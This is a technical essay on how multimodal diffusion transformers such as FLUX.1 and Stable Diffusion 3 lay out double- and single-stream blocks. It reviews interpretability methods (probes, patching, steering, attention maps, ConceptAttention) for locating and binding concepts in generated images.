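Sharing weights between text and image tokens doesn't save arithmetic. In a double-stream block, each token passes only through the weights for its own modality. That means 4d² attention weights and 8d² MLP weights, the same total of 12d² as in a single-stream block. Computing the attention scores also takes the same amount of arithmetic. If single-stream blocks run faster, it's because the hardware can handle two large matrix products more efficiently than eight smaller ones. Greenberg lists efficiency among the advantages of the parallel layout but gives no timings.

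The two kinds of block are hard to compare fairly because a result could favour either design depending on what the experimenter holds constant. With FLUX.1's width and number of weights, a developer could build about 35 double-stream blocks or 84 single-stream blocks. The single-stream stack would need about 2.4 times as much computation per picture. If both stacks had the same depth, the computation would be about equal, but the double-stream network would have 2.4 times as many weights.

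### Layouts of named models

Stable Diffusion 3 and its successor 3.5 use only double-stream blocks. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which traces how features influence each other inside these networks, counts 24 such blocks in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 13 of which have extra attention among image tokens.

According to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Qwen-Image also has separate weights for text and image in every block. Qwen-Image has the same width and MLP expansion as FLUX.1, but it has 60 blocks. If the form of its modulation layers also matches FLUX.1's, those blocks have 60 × 36d² = 20.4 billion weights. Sixty FLUX.1 single-stream blocks would have 8.5 billion.

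Like FLUX.1, FLUX.2 has double-stream blocks followed by single-stream blocks (Ge, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*), but it switches to single-stream blocks earlier. The [dev] version has 8 double-stream and 48 single-stream blocks, one block fewer in total than FLUX.1, and is twice as wide, at 6,144. Two smaller versions are both named [klein]. The one with 9 billion parameters has 8 double-stream and 24 single-stream blocks. The one with 4 billion has 5 and 20, according to mlx-community's *FLUX.2-klein-4B-bf16*, a conversion of the model for Apple computers.

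The number of blocks understates the double-stream part's share of the weights, since each double-stream block has two sets. If both kinds of block in a model have MLPs of the same size, one double-stream block has as many attention and MLP weights as two single-stream blocks. The last column therefore counts each double-stream block as two.

| Model | Double-stream blocks | Single-stream blocks | Attention and MLP weights in double-stream blocks |
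|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 24 | 0 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 24 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen-Image | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| FLUX.1 | 19 | 38 | 50% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | 8 | 24 | 40% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | 5 | 20 | 33% |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 8 | 48 | 25% |

Z-Image, another Alibaba model, relies on single-stream blocks, which share weights between text and image tokens, instead of double-stream ones. Alibaba has also released a generator with separate weights in every block.

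Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) presents FLUX 3, released in July 2026, as a model that learns from images, video and audio together in a "unified architecture". According to VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3 capable of generating images*, the company trained one model on all of these jointly rather than putting separate models behind a common interface. This doesn't show how the weights are organised, because a network of double-stream blocks is also one jointly trained model, and a designer could add a third set of weights for sound.

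The smaller models that followed provide more direct evidence. In September the company published the weights and code of a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model derived from the FLUX 3 backbone (Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026)). In October it released the weights of a 5.6-billion-parameter image model, according to kv.by's *Немецкая компания Black Forest Labs представила ИИ-модель FLUX 3 Image Klein*, a Russian-language news report. Anyone can count the blocks in models with public weights, but the full FLUX 3 remains proprietary. Its layout may differ, since the developers may have changed the number or type of blocks when they made the smaller versions.

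The kv.by report also lists two rivals, Qwen-Image 2.1 with 7 billion parameters and Krea 2 with 12.9 billion. Parameter counts alone don't determine the layout, since the calculation for FLUX.1 shows that 12 billion parameters could form 35 double-stream blocks, 84 single-stream blocks or many combinations of the two.

### Reasons for the layouts, and how good they are

Text and image tokens differ most when they enter the transformer. A text token comes from a language model that has already processed the whole prompt, while an image token is a linear transformation of 64 noisy numbers, so separate weights are most useful near the beginning. By the end of the double-stream blocks, the tokens have exchanged information many times, and training has pushed both kinds towards a form that the shared matrices can use. On this account, the double-stream blocks convert the tokens into a common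 format, and the single-stream blocks then form the image.

The reasons behind FLUX.1's architecture are undocumented, but Greenberg offers some plausible conjectures. He suggests that shared weights use parameters efficiently and may integrate text and image more closely, while separate weights let each kind of token develop specialised representations. The developers might have added single-stream blocks to give the model more capacity with only a moderate increase in resources.

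The memory calculation supports the last of these. It may also explain FLUX.2's choice, because the number of weights in a block grows with the square of its width. Doubling the width therefore makes each double-stream block about four times as large if its other proportions stay the same. If FLUX.2 [dev] had 56 double-stream blocks, it would need 75% more attention and MLP weights.

Esser and colleagues found that separate weights performed better, but each of their networks used one design throughout, and they trained them on a fairly small image dataset. Their result does not show how FLUX.1's 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks would compare with 57 blocks of either kind. Their plain transformer also applied shared weights to text and image tokens from the first block, where the two differ most, whereas FLUX.1 shares weights only after the double-stream blocks.

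Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and Z-Image use different layouts and all generate good pictures, so no single layout is necessary for that. They also differ in training data, text encoder and size, any of which could hide the effect of the layout. FLUX.1's split into 19 blocks with separate weights and 38 with shared weights is best understood as a choice that worked, not as evidence that text and image "merge" at block 20.

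### What "the text stream" means after the boundary

In a double-stream block, a researcher trying to weaken a concept can change the text key matrix and leave the image keys alone. The same edit in a single-stream block changes the keys of text and image tokens alike. If it suppresses a direction that represents blood in the word "blood", it also suppresses that direction in any image patch that uses it. The researcher may want this, but can no longer tell whether the effect came from the change to the text or to the image.

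In a single-stream block, the "text stream" is only a set of positions, which in FLUX.1 are the first 512 rows of the matrix. Methods that select rows still work because the model keeps the tokens in order. For example, researchers can block image rows from attending to text rows, or copy the text rows from one run into another. Removing an attention head, however, removes it for both text and image tokens.

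Shared weights also complicate methods that break activations into features. Mazur and colleagues train a separate small network for each stream of a block to imitate its MLP with a limited number of interpretable features. This method requires each stream to have its own MLP, and they apply it only to double-stream blocks. When they change a feature in FLUX.1, the altered activations still pass through all 38 single-stream blocks before the picture appears. The final picture can show whether the change had an effect, but the feature graph does not show how the later blocks used it.

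A feature dictionary for single-stream blocks would have to cover both text and image tokens, unless the researcher separated the rows by hand. If it were trained on all rows equally, image content would dominate. With a ten-word prompt and a 512 by 512 pixel picture, only about a dozen of the 1,536 rows (less than 1%) represent words.

The same block number can refer to different kinds of block in different models. The 30th block of Qwen-Image has separate weights for text, while the 30th block of FLUX.1 is its 11th single-stream block and uses the same weights for text and image. Some studies also number the two kinds of block separately, so "block 10" in a FLUX model can be a double-stream or a single-stream block. A concept that appears halfway through one model therefore may not appear at the same block number or relative depth in another.

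Even after ten blocks of shared weights, the text positions in FLUX.2 can hold colour information in a form that the first block can process as text. Ge and colleagues tested this with instructions such as "draw a cup in this color", where only a reference picture showed the colour. They took the vectors at the text positions after the 10th single-stream block and used them as the text input for a new generation, which had an empty prompt and no reference picture. A language model that judged the results found the reference colour in all 320 tests.

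## What it means for a concept to be bound, and what could show it

Ge and colleagues describe the reference colour in FLUX.2's text tokens as a binding between text and image. Each of their colour tests asked for one object in one colour, so the colour could not go to the wrong object. A network could pass all 320 tests and still swap the colours of a red cube and a blue ball, which would be a failure of binding in a different sense. Vision science uses "binding" in further senses. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021) lists the binding of properties to objects, objects to locations, and objects across time.

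### Four separate claims

Studies of image generators make four claims that are easy to confuse. Each is about a place in the network, meaning a set of tokens at a particular block and denoising step.

- The activations *represent* a concept if a decoder that sees only them can tell, on new examples, whether the concept is present, and does so better than by guessing.
- The image tokens *localise* a concept if the decoder can also tell which of them cover it.
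- The activations carry *attribute binding* if they differ between scenes that contain the same attributes and objects in different pairings.
- *Cross-modal binding* holds if changing the content of certain text tokens changes the corresponding content of certain image or reference tokens, or the other way round.

Only the last definition is about cause and effect. The other three can hold even if the network never uses the information.

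Suppose the prompt "a red cube and a blue ball" produces a blue cube and a red ball. Only the attribute binding has failed. The activations still represent red, and the image tokens localise it in the ball. There is also a cross-modal link, since removing the word "red" would probably remove the red from the picture.

### Why adding features loses the pairing

If each feature has its own position in a vector, in the order red, blue, cube, ball, then red is (1, 0, 0, 0), blue is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. Adding the four vectors for "a red cube and a blue ball" gives (1, 1, 1, 1). "A blue cube and a red ball" gives the same result, because it adds the same four vectors. Using longer or overlapping vectors doesn't solve this problem. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this "superposition catastrophe" with a red apple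 and a green pear.

One solution is a second operation that combines an attribute with its object before anything is added. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) describes such an operation, also called binding, which researchers introduced to preserve the arrangement of objects. A simple version multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If red is (1, 1, −1, −1) and cube is (1, −1, 1, −1), their product is (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying that product by cube again gives back red, the cube's colour.

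The product no longer resembles its parts. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* expresses the difference with dot products, as its formulas show for any two such vectors a and b:

(a + b) · a > 0

(a * b) · a = 0

In the example, the sum of red and cube has a dot product of 4 with red, while their product has a dot product of 0 with red. A researcher searching for the red direction would find it in the sum but not in the product.

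Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, turn the distinction into a measurement. Their feature code F lists which features a scene contains, and their object code O lists which combinations it contains. The binding information in a representation Z is the amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about O. Subtracting the information about F leaves the part that only the pairing can explain:

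I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

Here H is uncertainty in bits. F is the same for both cube-and-ball scenes. If the scenes are equally likely, O has one bit of uncertainty, and the summed vector (1, 1, 1, 1) does not reduce it.

A network that divides a picture into tokens can also use position to keep features paired. If tokens on the left contain red and cube, (1, 0, 1, 0), and tokens on the right contain blue and ball, (0, 1, 0, 1), their positions preserve the pairing even though each token only adds its features. Huang and colleagues compared the two arrangements in DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that analyses pictures rather than generating them, using scenes with 18 coloured shapes each. Their best decoder recovered 48.5% of the binding information from the vector that summarises the whole picture, and 92.2% from the full set of image tokens.

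### How words reach the right positions

A generator starts from noise, so at first the image has no cube region to which the word "red" could be bound. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, studied how such a region might arise. They trained small transformers on pictures of two shapes with prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". These were cross-attention models, so the text tokens never attended to the image.

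In one version, each word had a fixed random vector plus a code for its place in the prompt. The researchers found two attention heads with different roles. One matched relation words with image positions, so "above" got more attention from tokens near the top of the picture. It was active from the first denoising step, before the picture had any content, and marked the area where the first object should go. The other became active later and connected each object's image tokens with the word for its shape. Without the place codes, accuracy on colour pairings and spatial relations was much worse, because the model received the same word vectors for a prompt and the version with its words swapped.

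When Wang and colleagues used T5 as the text encoder, the model learned a different method. T5 had already mixed the words' meanings, and the image tokens took both the relation and the object from a single text token. The two versions performed about equally well on ordinary prompts, but adding one filler word made the T5 version's accuracy collapse. A correct picture therefore doesn't show how the network made the pairing. FLUX.1 also relies on T5 for word order, but it is far larger and its text tokens can attend to the image.

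### Methods that read the network

An attention map shows how strongly some tokens attended to others. If the cube's image tokens give the word "red" a high weight, information could have passed from the word to that region, but the map doesn't show what information passed or whether it changed the picture. A low weight doesn't rule out a connection either, because information about redness could have reached the region in an earlier block or through another text token. *Seg4Diff* (2025) therefore follows its attention analysis of Stable Diffusion 3 with an experiment that disturbs attention in selected blocks to test whether they affect how well the picture matches the prompt.

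A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, used probes on FLUX.1 [dev] with prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book", for which the model sometimes leaves out an object. They trained a linear probe for each of 1,368 attention heads to predict, from the key vector of the object's word, whether the object would appear in the finished picture. Accuracy was close to chance in the early blocks and reached 91.0% in the best head, which was in the middle of the network.

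The text tokens therefore contain information about the picture's content. If the probes had only learned which objects FLUX.1 tends to omit, probes in the early blocks should have succeeded too, because the object's identity is available in its word from the start.

A probe's failure to find binding information is weak evidence that the information is absent. On DINOv2's summary vector, Huang and colleagues' linear probe recovered only 14.3% of the binding information, while a deeper probe recovered 48.5%. After they subtracted the information about features, the linear probe recovered 0.8% and the deeper one 42.4%. If they had used only the linear probe, they would have concluded that the vector contained almost no pairings. A quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of activations, did almost as well as the deeper one, as one would expect if DINOv2 combined colours and shapes by something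 like multiplication.

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation h into a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each z is its strength, and training keeps most strengths at zero. (The transcoders of Mazur and colleagues are similar, but predict an MLP's output from its input.) If a feature is active on red patches in many pictures and inactive elsewhere, the activations represent red. The label "red" is still the researcher's interpretation, and the feature might also respond to warm light. If no feature matches a concept, the autoencoder may have split the concept among several features or left it in the reconstruction error. A list of active features also resembles the feature code F, so finding "red" and "cube" shows a pairing only if both are active in the same image token or one feature represents the combination.

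### Methods that change the network's activity

Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting a head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues removed what the first of their two heads took from relation words, and the share of pictures with the correct spatial relation fell from 67% to 33%. Removing other heads had a negligible effect on that share. This comparison matters because an ablation can do damage simply by creating activations that never occurred in training. The layout therefore depended on this head under these conditions, but the head might only pass on what other components computed. When an ablation has no effect, the component may be irrelevant, or another component may have compensated for its removal.

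Attention knockout blocks one attention route while leaving the tokens in place. When Ge and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to the reference picture, the reference colour disappeared from 86.2% of the results. When they stopped image tokens from attending to it, the colour disappeared from only 13.4%. The colour therefore depends mainly on the route through the text. The direct route could still carry colour despite the small effect of the second knockout, because the route through the text remained open. Ge and colleagues suspect backup routes, since neither knockout gave a perfectly clean result.

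Activation patching copies activations from a source run into a target run. In 448 such tests, Ge and colleagues copied the activations of all the text tokens from one edit into another that had the same instruction but a different reference colour. The source colour appeared in 92.0% of the results, so the copied activations were enough to transfer the colour, but copying every text token can't show which of them mattered. When the reference pictures showed people, the source person's identity appeared in only 0.7% of tests. This alone doesn't show that the text tokens lacked the identity, because the target run still had its own reference picture, which could have overridden the copied activations.

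A patching test of attribute binding should use two prompts that contain the same words in different pairings, such as "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball". If copying some activations from one run into the other swaps the colours, those activations must have carried the pairing, since both runs contain all four features.

Steering adds a chosen direction d to an activation, with a strength α:

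h ← h + α·d

Baek and colleagues computed an "omission" direction by taking the average key vector of words whose objects were missing and subtracting the average for words whose objects appeared. When they added this direction to the words' keys in the 300 heads with the best probes, FLUX.1's score rose from 0.81 to 0.92 on prompts with two objects and from 0.18 to 0.40 on prompts with six.

They interpret this as making the model more aware that something is missing. A possible simpler explanation is that the change makes other tokens attend more to the neglected word, since a token's key determines only how much attention the token receives. Steering shows that a direction can influence the picture, but the unmodified network may not use the direction that way.

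Steering can also fail for reasons unrelated to the direction. Mazur and colleagues found a feature in FLUX.1 [schnell], the four-step version, that appeared to suppress cats when the prompt asked for a dog. Inverting it turned none of 36 dogs into cats. When they also weakened the features for "dog", a cat replaced the dog in 36.1% of pictures. Weakening the dog features even more strongly, but without inverting the cat feature, produced a cat in only 2.8%.

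### Three mistaken inferences

A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. For example, a probe might well find the colour of the cube in the text tokens that leave FLUX.1's last block, but the model discards those tokens. Huang and colleagues warn that their probes measure what can be decoded and don't show that a model uses it.

The best place to change a concept also isn't necessarily the place that stores it. Suppose block 5, and no other block, adds 2 to the number for "red" in an image token's residual stream. Subtracting 2 after block 5, block 8 or block 12 would remove the red, as long as no block had used it before the edit.

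*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing in language models doesn't show which layer's weights to edit to change a fact. Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching that damages the input, then looks for the layers where restoring the original activations brings back the fact. An edit in an earlier or later layer could override the stored information, so a successful edit doesn't confirm where the fact was stored.

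Baek and colleagues' work has a similar gap in time between detection and steering. Their probes were most accurate at intermediate denoising steps, but the team steered from the first step onwards because objects form early. A missing object is easiest to detect once the rest of the picture exists, and by then it may be too late to add it.

Finally, the effect of one block depends on what later blocks do. Suppose three blocks each add 1 to the redness of the cube's tokens, and the cube comes out red if the total is at least 2. Removing any one block leaves the cube red, so ablating them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters, even though removing two changes the cube's colour. Repetition like this is plausible in a multimodal diffusion transformer because image tokens can attend to the word "red" again in every block.

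The text tokens also start over at every denoising step, so the next step can undo the effect of an intervention made in only one step. An intervention may also show no effect because it comes too late. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed text features for "cat" in the first two of four steps, the cat disappeared from 72.2% of pictures. Suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it, presumably because the latent already contained the cat.

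Later blocks may also remove information that earlier blocks added to the text tokens. Ge and colleagues also reused text tokens from an edit that showed a capybara in a fictional style. The new picture had the style if the tokens came from the eighth double-stream block, but not if they came from later blocks. The later blocks may have removed the style from the text tokens after the image tokens had received it, or they may have kept it in a form that the first block of the new run couldn't process.

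### A concept that arises from harmless words

*Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that tests all these definitions. "Kids", "drink" and "wine" are harmless words, but together they can produce a picture of underage drinking. The paper calls several concepts occurring together a combination, and the label for the resulting picture a theme. "Boys drink beer" is a different combination with the same theme. Successful erasure must make the theme much less likely while leaving the model able to draw children and wine.

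Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, express the problem with a safety judgement S, which is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. For two concepts v₁ and v₂,

S(v₁) = 1, S(v₂) = 1, but S(picture of v₁ and v₂ together) = 0

A picture counts only if both concepts appear in it. Otherwise, a model that left out the wine would seem to have a safety mechanism. Across the 13 models tested, those that followed prompts more faithfully tended to produce more of these unsafe pictures.

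A linear probe on the text tokens could detect "underage drinking" in many prompts even if nothing in the network represented that theme, because the probe itself can combine the parts. Suppose one activation is 1 when the prompt mentions children and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when it mentions wine and 0 otherwise. The probe can compute children + wine − 1.5, which is positive only when both are present.

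Better test prompts would be "a child with wine beside an adult with juice" and "a child with juice beside an adult with wine". They contain the same words, but only the first describes underage drinking, so telling them apart requires attribute binding. A map of the image tokens would not be enough to show this binding, because it could localise the child and the glass, but the theme depends on the relation between them.

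If the network represents the theme as a unit, a direction found with "kids drink wine" should also work for "boys drink beer", and removing it should not affect pictures of children alone or wine alone. A text encoder that is a capable language model might well provide such a direction before the first denoising step. If no such direction exists, the network may represent only the parts and their pairing, and the viewer infers the theme from the finished picture.

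Given the model's weights and a sampler that adds no further randomness, the prompt and the initial noise determine everything in the picture, so the presence of information about a concept at the start doesn't show where the concept is. To support a useful claim about its location, researchers need to find activations from which a simple decoder can read the concept, and show that altering them changes the concept selectively.

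Even then, the boundary of the concept depends partly on facts outside the network. If a country raised its drinking age from 18 to 21, pictures of 19-year-olds drinking wine there would become pictures of underage drinking, even though no weight or activation had changed.

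## Where in the image a concept lies: attention maps and attention outputs

To find the cube in an unfinished picture, a researcher can look up how much attention each image token gives to the word "cube" and display the weights as a heat map. For a 512 by 512 pixel picture, the 1,024 weights form a grid of 32 by 32 squares. FLUX.1 [dev] produces one such map for each of its 24 heads, in each of its 57 blocks, at every denoising step. In a 28-step run that makes 38,304 maps, so researchers usually average them. *RegionRoute* (2026), a method for changing the style of one part of a picture, uses the following average for FLUX.1 Kontext, an editing version of FLUX.1:

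M(i) = average over blocks, heads and text tokens k of A(i, k)

Here A(i, k) is the attention weight from image token i to text token k, and k runs over the tokens in the chosen word or phrase.

Averaging over heads makes the maps faint, because most heads give little weight to any given word. *SACE* (2026) reports an example from a different kind of generator, a visual autoregressive model, which builds a picture from coarse to fine. The word "nude" in a 12-token prompt received an average weight of only 0.045 across 1,120 heads, but up to 0.8 in a few specialised heads. The average would be about 0.045 if, for example, 5% of the heads gave the word 0.8 and the rest gave it 0.005. Some of the weight also goes to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning.

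A heat map from joint attention can even highlight the wrong place. In the earlier example with the prompt "a cube", the cube region had a score of 2 with the word and the background had −1. But most of the cube region's attention went to itself, so its weight on the word was 0.12, while the background's was 0.24. A heat map of those weights would be brighter in the background. The numbers are invented, but this can happen in a real model because text and image keys share one softmax.

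### What each part of the attention matrix contains

Shin and colleagues examined all four parts of the attention matrix in Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. They applied principal component analysis to the part where image tokens attend to image tokens. This method finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of numbers. The six strongest patterns followed the layout and shapes of the picture.

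The text-to-text part of the attention matrix was mostly diagonal, meaning that each token attended mainly to itself. Tokens at the start and end of the prompt received extra attention, as did those at the boundary between CLIP and T5 in Stable Diffusion 3. The diagonal pattern suggests that little information passes between words inside the generator, perhaps because the text encoder has already combined them.

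The two remaining parts link words to regions, more clearly when image tokens attend to a word than when the word attends to image tokens. The choice of text encoder also mattered, but the paper describes its effect inconsistently. The main text calls the maps from T5's tokens more precise than those from CLIP's, while the appendix describes CLIP's maps as more localised and T5's as more spread out. For example, T5's map for "blue sky" also highlights the ocean.

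To compare the importance of the four parts, Shin and colleagues took attention weights from a run with a prompt about a dancing bear and inserted them into a run with an empty prompt. The weights between image tokens preserved most of the layout, and the weights between text tokens had almost no effect. However, the test is biased against the text weights, because the inserted weights multiply the values of the second run, whose text tokens have no information about a bear to pass on.

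### Good and bad blocks

Some blocks give much clearer heat maps than others. Shin and colleagues ranked the blocks by generating pictures for 100 prompts and comparing each block's maps with outlines from Grounded SAM2, a separate network that finds named objects in pictures. They ranked the blocks on three error measures and combined the rankings. They repeated the comparison after Gaussian smoothing, which blends each patch's value with those of its neighbours.

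| Model | Blocks | Best five, unsmoothed | Best five, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 24 | 7, 8, 5, 4, 9 | 7, 8, 5, 4, 9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 24 | 7, 8, 5, 9, 6 | 7, 9, 8, 5, 10 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 38 | 18, 16, 29, 21, 14 | 18, 21, 20, 24, 16 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 57 | 11, 50, 18, 13, 10 | 18, 17, 12, 14, 11 |

The first and last blocks gave noisy maps in every model. The best maps came from the first 40% of the blocks in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium but from around the middle in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so the depth at which words best match image regions differs between models.

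The maps were also noisier in larger models. Smoothing the maps hardly changed the rankings in the two Medium models but changed them a lot in the larger ones, which suggests that some blocks' maps mark the right region but patch-to-patch noise obscures it. Shin and colleagues compare this noise with similar artefacts in large vision transformers. Extra tokens called registers can remove those artefacts, but adding them to an image generator would require retraining it. Model size may not be the only cause of the noise, since FLUX.1 also differs from the Stable Diffusion models in its text encoders, training and blocks.

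FLUX.1's single-stream blocks can localise words too. Shin and colleagues saw the outlines of objects in them, and one of these blocks, block 50, ranked second before smoothing. After smoothing, the best five were all double-stream blocks. *Does FLUX Already Know How to Perform Physically Plausible Image Composition?* (2025) reports a similar test with 100 other prompts, 20 denoising steps and outlines from SAM. Of the 57 blocks, the last double-stream block gave the most accurate map. That is probably Shin and colleagues' block 18, if they count from zero.

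### Using the maps to edit pictures

Shin and colleagues use heat maps to confine an edit to one object. The source prompt might ask for musical notes wrapped around the Earth and the edited prompt for notes around the Moon. The model runs both prompts side by side. In each of the first half of the steps, the method takes the maps for the changed words from the five best blocks, smooths them and marks every patch above a threshold in either run. It then combines the two latents with this mask m, which is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside:

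z_edit ← m ⊙ z_edit + (1 − m) ⊙ z_source

Outside the mask, the edited picture keeps the source picture's latent, so the notes stay as they were. The maps add little time because only five blocks have to output their attention weights. In FLUX.1 [dev], an edit took 55.9 seconds with the maps and 53.7 seconds without them.

The threshold controls how much can change. The method was tested on PIE-Bench, a collection of 700 edits to existing pictures, in combination with RF inversion, which finds a noisy latent from which the model can approximately reproduce a picture. A threshold of 0.5 kept the background closer to the original than RF inversion alone (24.8 decibels against 23.7, where higher means closer) and matched the edited region to the prompt about equally well. With a threshold of 0.2, the edited region matched the prompt better, but the background score fell to 19.9 decibels.

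These results show that the maps mark roughly the right region, but not that FLUX.1 itself uses the link between word and region. The blending takes place outside the network and would work the same way with a hand-drawn mask.

### ConceptAttention: adding tokens that only read

A direct heat map exists only for words in the prompt. If the prompt doesn't include "sky", mapping it directly requires adding the word, which may change the image. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using additional tokens that attend to the image but can't influence it.

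The user chooses a few one-word concepts, such as "cube" and "ball", and T5 turns each into a vector. These concept tokens then pass through FLUX.1's double-stream blocks alongside the ordinary tokens. Each block treats them as text, using its existing text weights to compute their queries, keys and values. If C contains the normalised and modulated concept tokens as rows,

Q_c = C · Wq_txt, K_c = C · Wk_txt, V_c = C · Wv_txt

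The concept tokens attend to the image tokens and to one another, but not to the prompt. With [K_img ; K_c] standing for the image keys stacked on top of the concept keys, their attention outputs are

O_c = softmax(Q_c [K_img ; K_c]ᵀ / √dₖ) [V_img ; V_c]

The image and prompt tokens perform their usual joint attention without the concept keys or values, so the concept tokens don't change the picture. The block adds O_c to the concept tokens' own residual stream and applies the text MLP, as it does for prompt tokens. Each concept token therefore reaches the next block with information about this particular picture.

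To make the map, the method compares the attention output of each image token with that of each concept token. For image token i and concept c,

S(i, c) = softmax over concepts of (o_i · o_c)

The softmax is taken across the concepts, so a higher score for one concept at a patch lowers the weights of the others there. The final map is the average over the chosen blocks. The method needs no training, and all its weights come from FLUX.1.

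### An example with two concepts and three patches

Suppose a picture has three patches, which show a cube, a ball partly in front of a cube, and the floor. Their image values are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), in that order. The concept tokens have values of (1, 0) for "cube" and (0, 1) for "ball".

The "cube" token's scaled scores are 2 with the cube patch, 1 with itself and 0 with everything else. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and three 1s, which add up to 13.11. The weights are therefore 0.56 on the cube patch, 0.21 on itself and 0.08 on each of the others. Its output is

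0.56 × (2, 0) + 0.08 × (0, 2) + 0.08 × (0, 0) + 0.21 × (1, 0) + 0.08 × (0, 1) ≈ (1.33, 0.23)

If "ball" has the matching scores, its output is (0.23, 1.33). Now suppose that ordinary joint attention has given the three patches the outputs in the second column below. The dot products and the softmax then give:

| Patch | Attention output | Product with "cube" | Product with "ball" | Share for "cube" | Share for "ball" |
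|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | (2, 0) | 2.67 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ball in front of cube | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.01 | 2.12 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Floor | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The shares must add up to 1 even for the floor, which is neither a cube nor a ball, so Helbling and colleagues add general concepts such as "background", "grass" and "sky" to the list.

### Segmentation tests

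Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They encoded each photograph as a latent, added noise and passed it through FLUX.1 [schnell]. They used ImageNet-Segmentation, which contains 4,276 pictures from 445 categories, usually with one main object. From Pascal VOC 2012 they used 930 pictures with a single class of object and a larger set of 1,449 that also includes pictures with several classes.

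The method received the object's name and had to locate the object in the picture. In pictures with one object, a patch counted as part of the object if its value exceeded the map's average. In pictures with several objects, each patch was assigned to the concept with the highest value there. The main score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), divides the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover. If each region has 100 patches and they share 80, the score is 80 / 120, or 67%.

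| Method | Network | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one class | Pascal VOC, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 | 71.0% | 76.5% | 51.4% |
| Raw attention | FLUX.1 | 59.9% | 54.8% | 27.0% |
| Self-attention | DINO | 69.4% | 64.3% | not applicable |
| DAAM (cross-attention) | SDXL, a U-Net | 64.6% | 56.0% | 11.0% |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5% | 56.2% | 38.1% |

DINO learned from images without text, so its maps can't distinguish one named class from another. On ImageNet-Segmentation, where that hardly matters, it came within two points of ConceptAttention. In the published version of the paper, Helbling and colleagues compare ConceptAttention with 15 other methods and also apply it to video.

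The raw attention baseline uses the queries of text tokens and the keys of image tokens, so it measures how strongly text tokens attend to image tokens. Shin and colleagues found that attention from image tokens to text tokens gives better maps, especially in selected blocks. Comparing attention outputs with this baseline therefore doesn't show how far they would beat the best raw attention map.

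The gap also depends on the score. Mean average precision measures how well a map ranks the object's patches above the background, without depending on a single threshold. On Pascal VOC pictures with one class, it was 90.2% for ConceptAttention and 89.1% for raw attention, although their mIoU differed by almost 22 points. Suppose three object patches have values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, and three background patches have 0.1 each. The ranking is perfect, but a threshold at the mean, 0.27, accepts only one of the object patches. For these pictures, raw attention seems to contain much of the same information as ConceptAttention, but a simple threshold extracts it poorly.

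### Layers, noise and the role of attention

On ImageNet-Segmentation, later double-stream blocks gave better maps than earlier ones, and combining all of them worked better than any single block. For the main results, Helbling and colleagues averaged the maps from the last ten. In FLUX.1, the double-stream blocks make up the first third of the network, so the improvement across them is compatible with Shin and colleagues' finding that maps get noisy towards the end of the stack.

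Segmentation worked best at about the halfway noise level, t = 0.5, because too little of the photograph survives at high noise, and when almost no noise remains, removing it hardly requires the network to identify objects.

What the concept tokens were allowed to read made the largest difference:

| Concept tokens read | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Image tokens and other concepts | 71.0% |
| Image tokens only | 62.0% |
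| Other concepts only | 34.9% |
| Nothing | 35.7% |

So the word's own vector is of little use until it contains information from the image. Helbling and colleagues suggest that attending to one another helps the concept tokens move apart and keeps their maps from overlapping, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

### Why attention outputs can be sharper than attention weights

An attention weight ignores the value it multiplies, while an attention output is the mixture of values that the token has received. If a_cm is the weight with which concept c reads token m, and a_in the weight with which image token i reads token n, the dot product of their outputs is

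o_c · o_i = Σ_m Σ_n a_cm · a_in · (v_m · v_n)

The product is large when the concept and the patch attend to tokens with similar values, even if they don't attend to each other. For example, a patch in the middle of the cube's plain red face may not attend to the word "cube", but if it and the concept token both attend to the cube's edges, their outputs will be similar.

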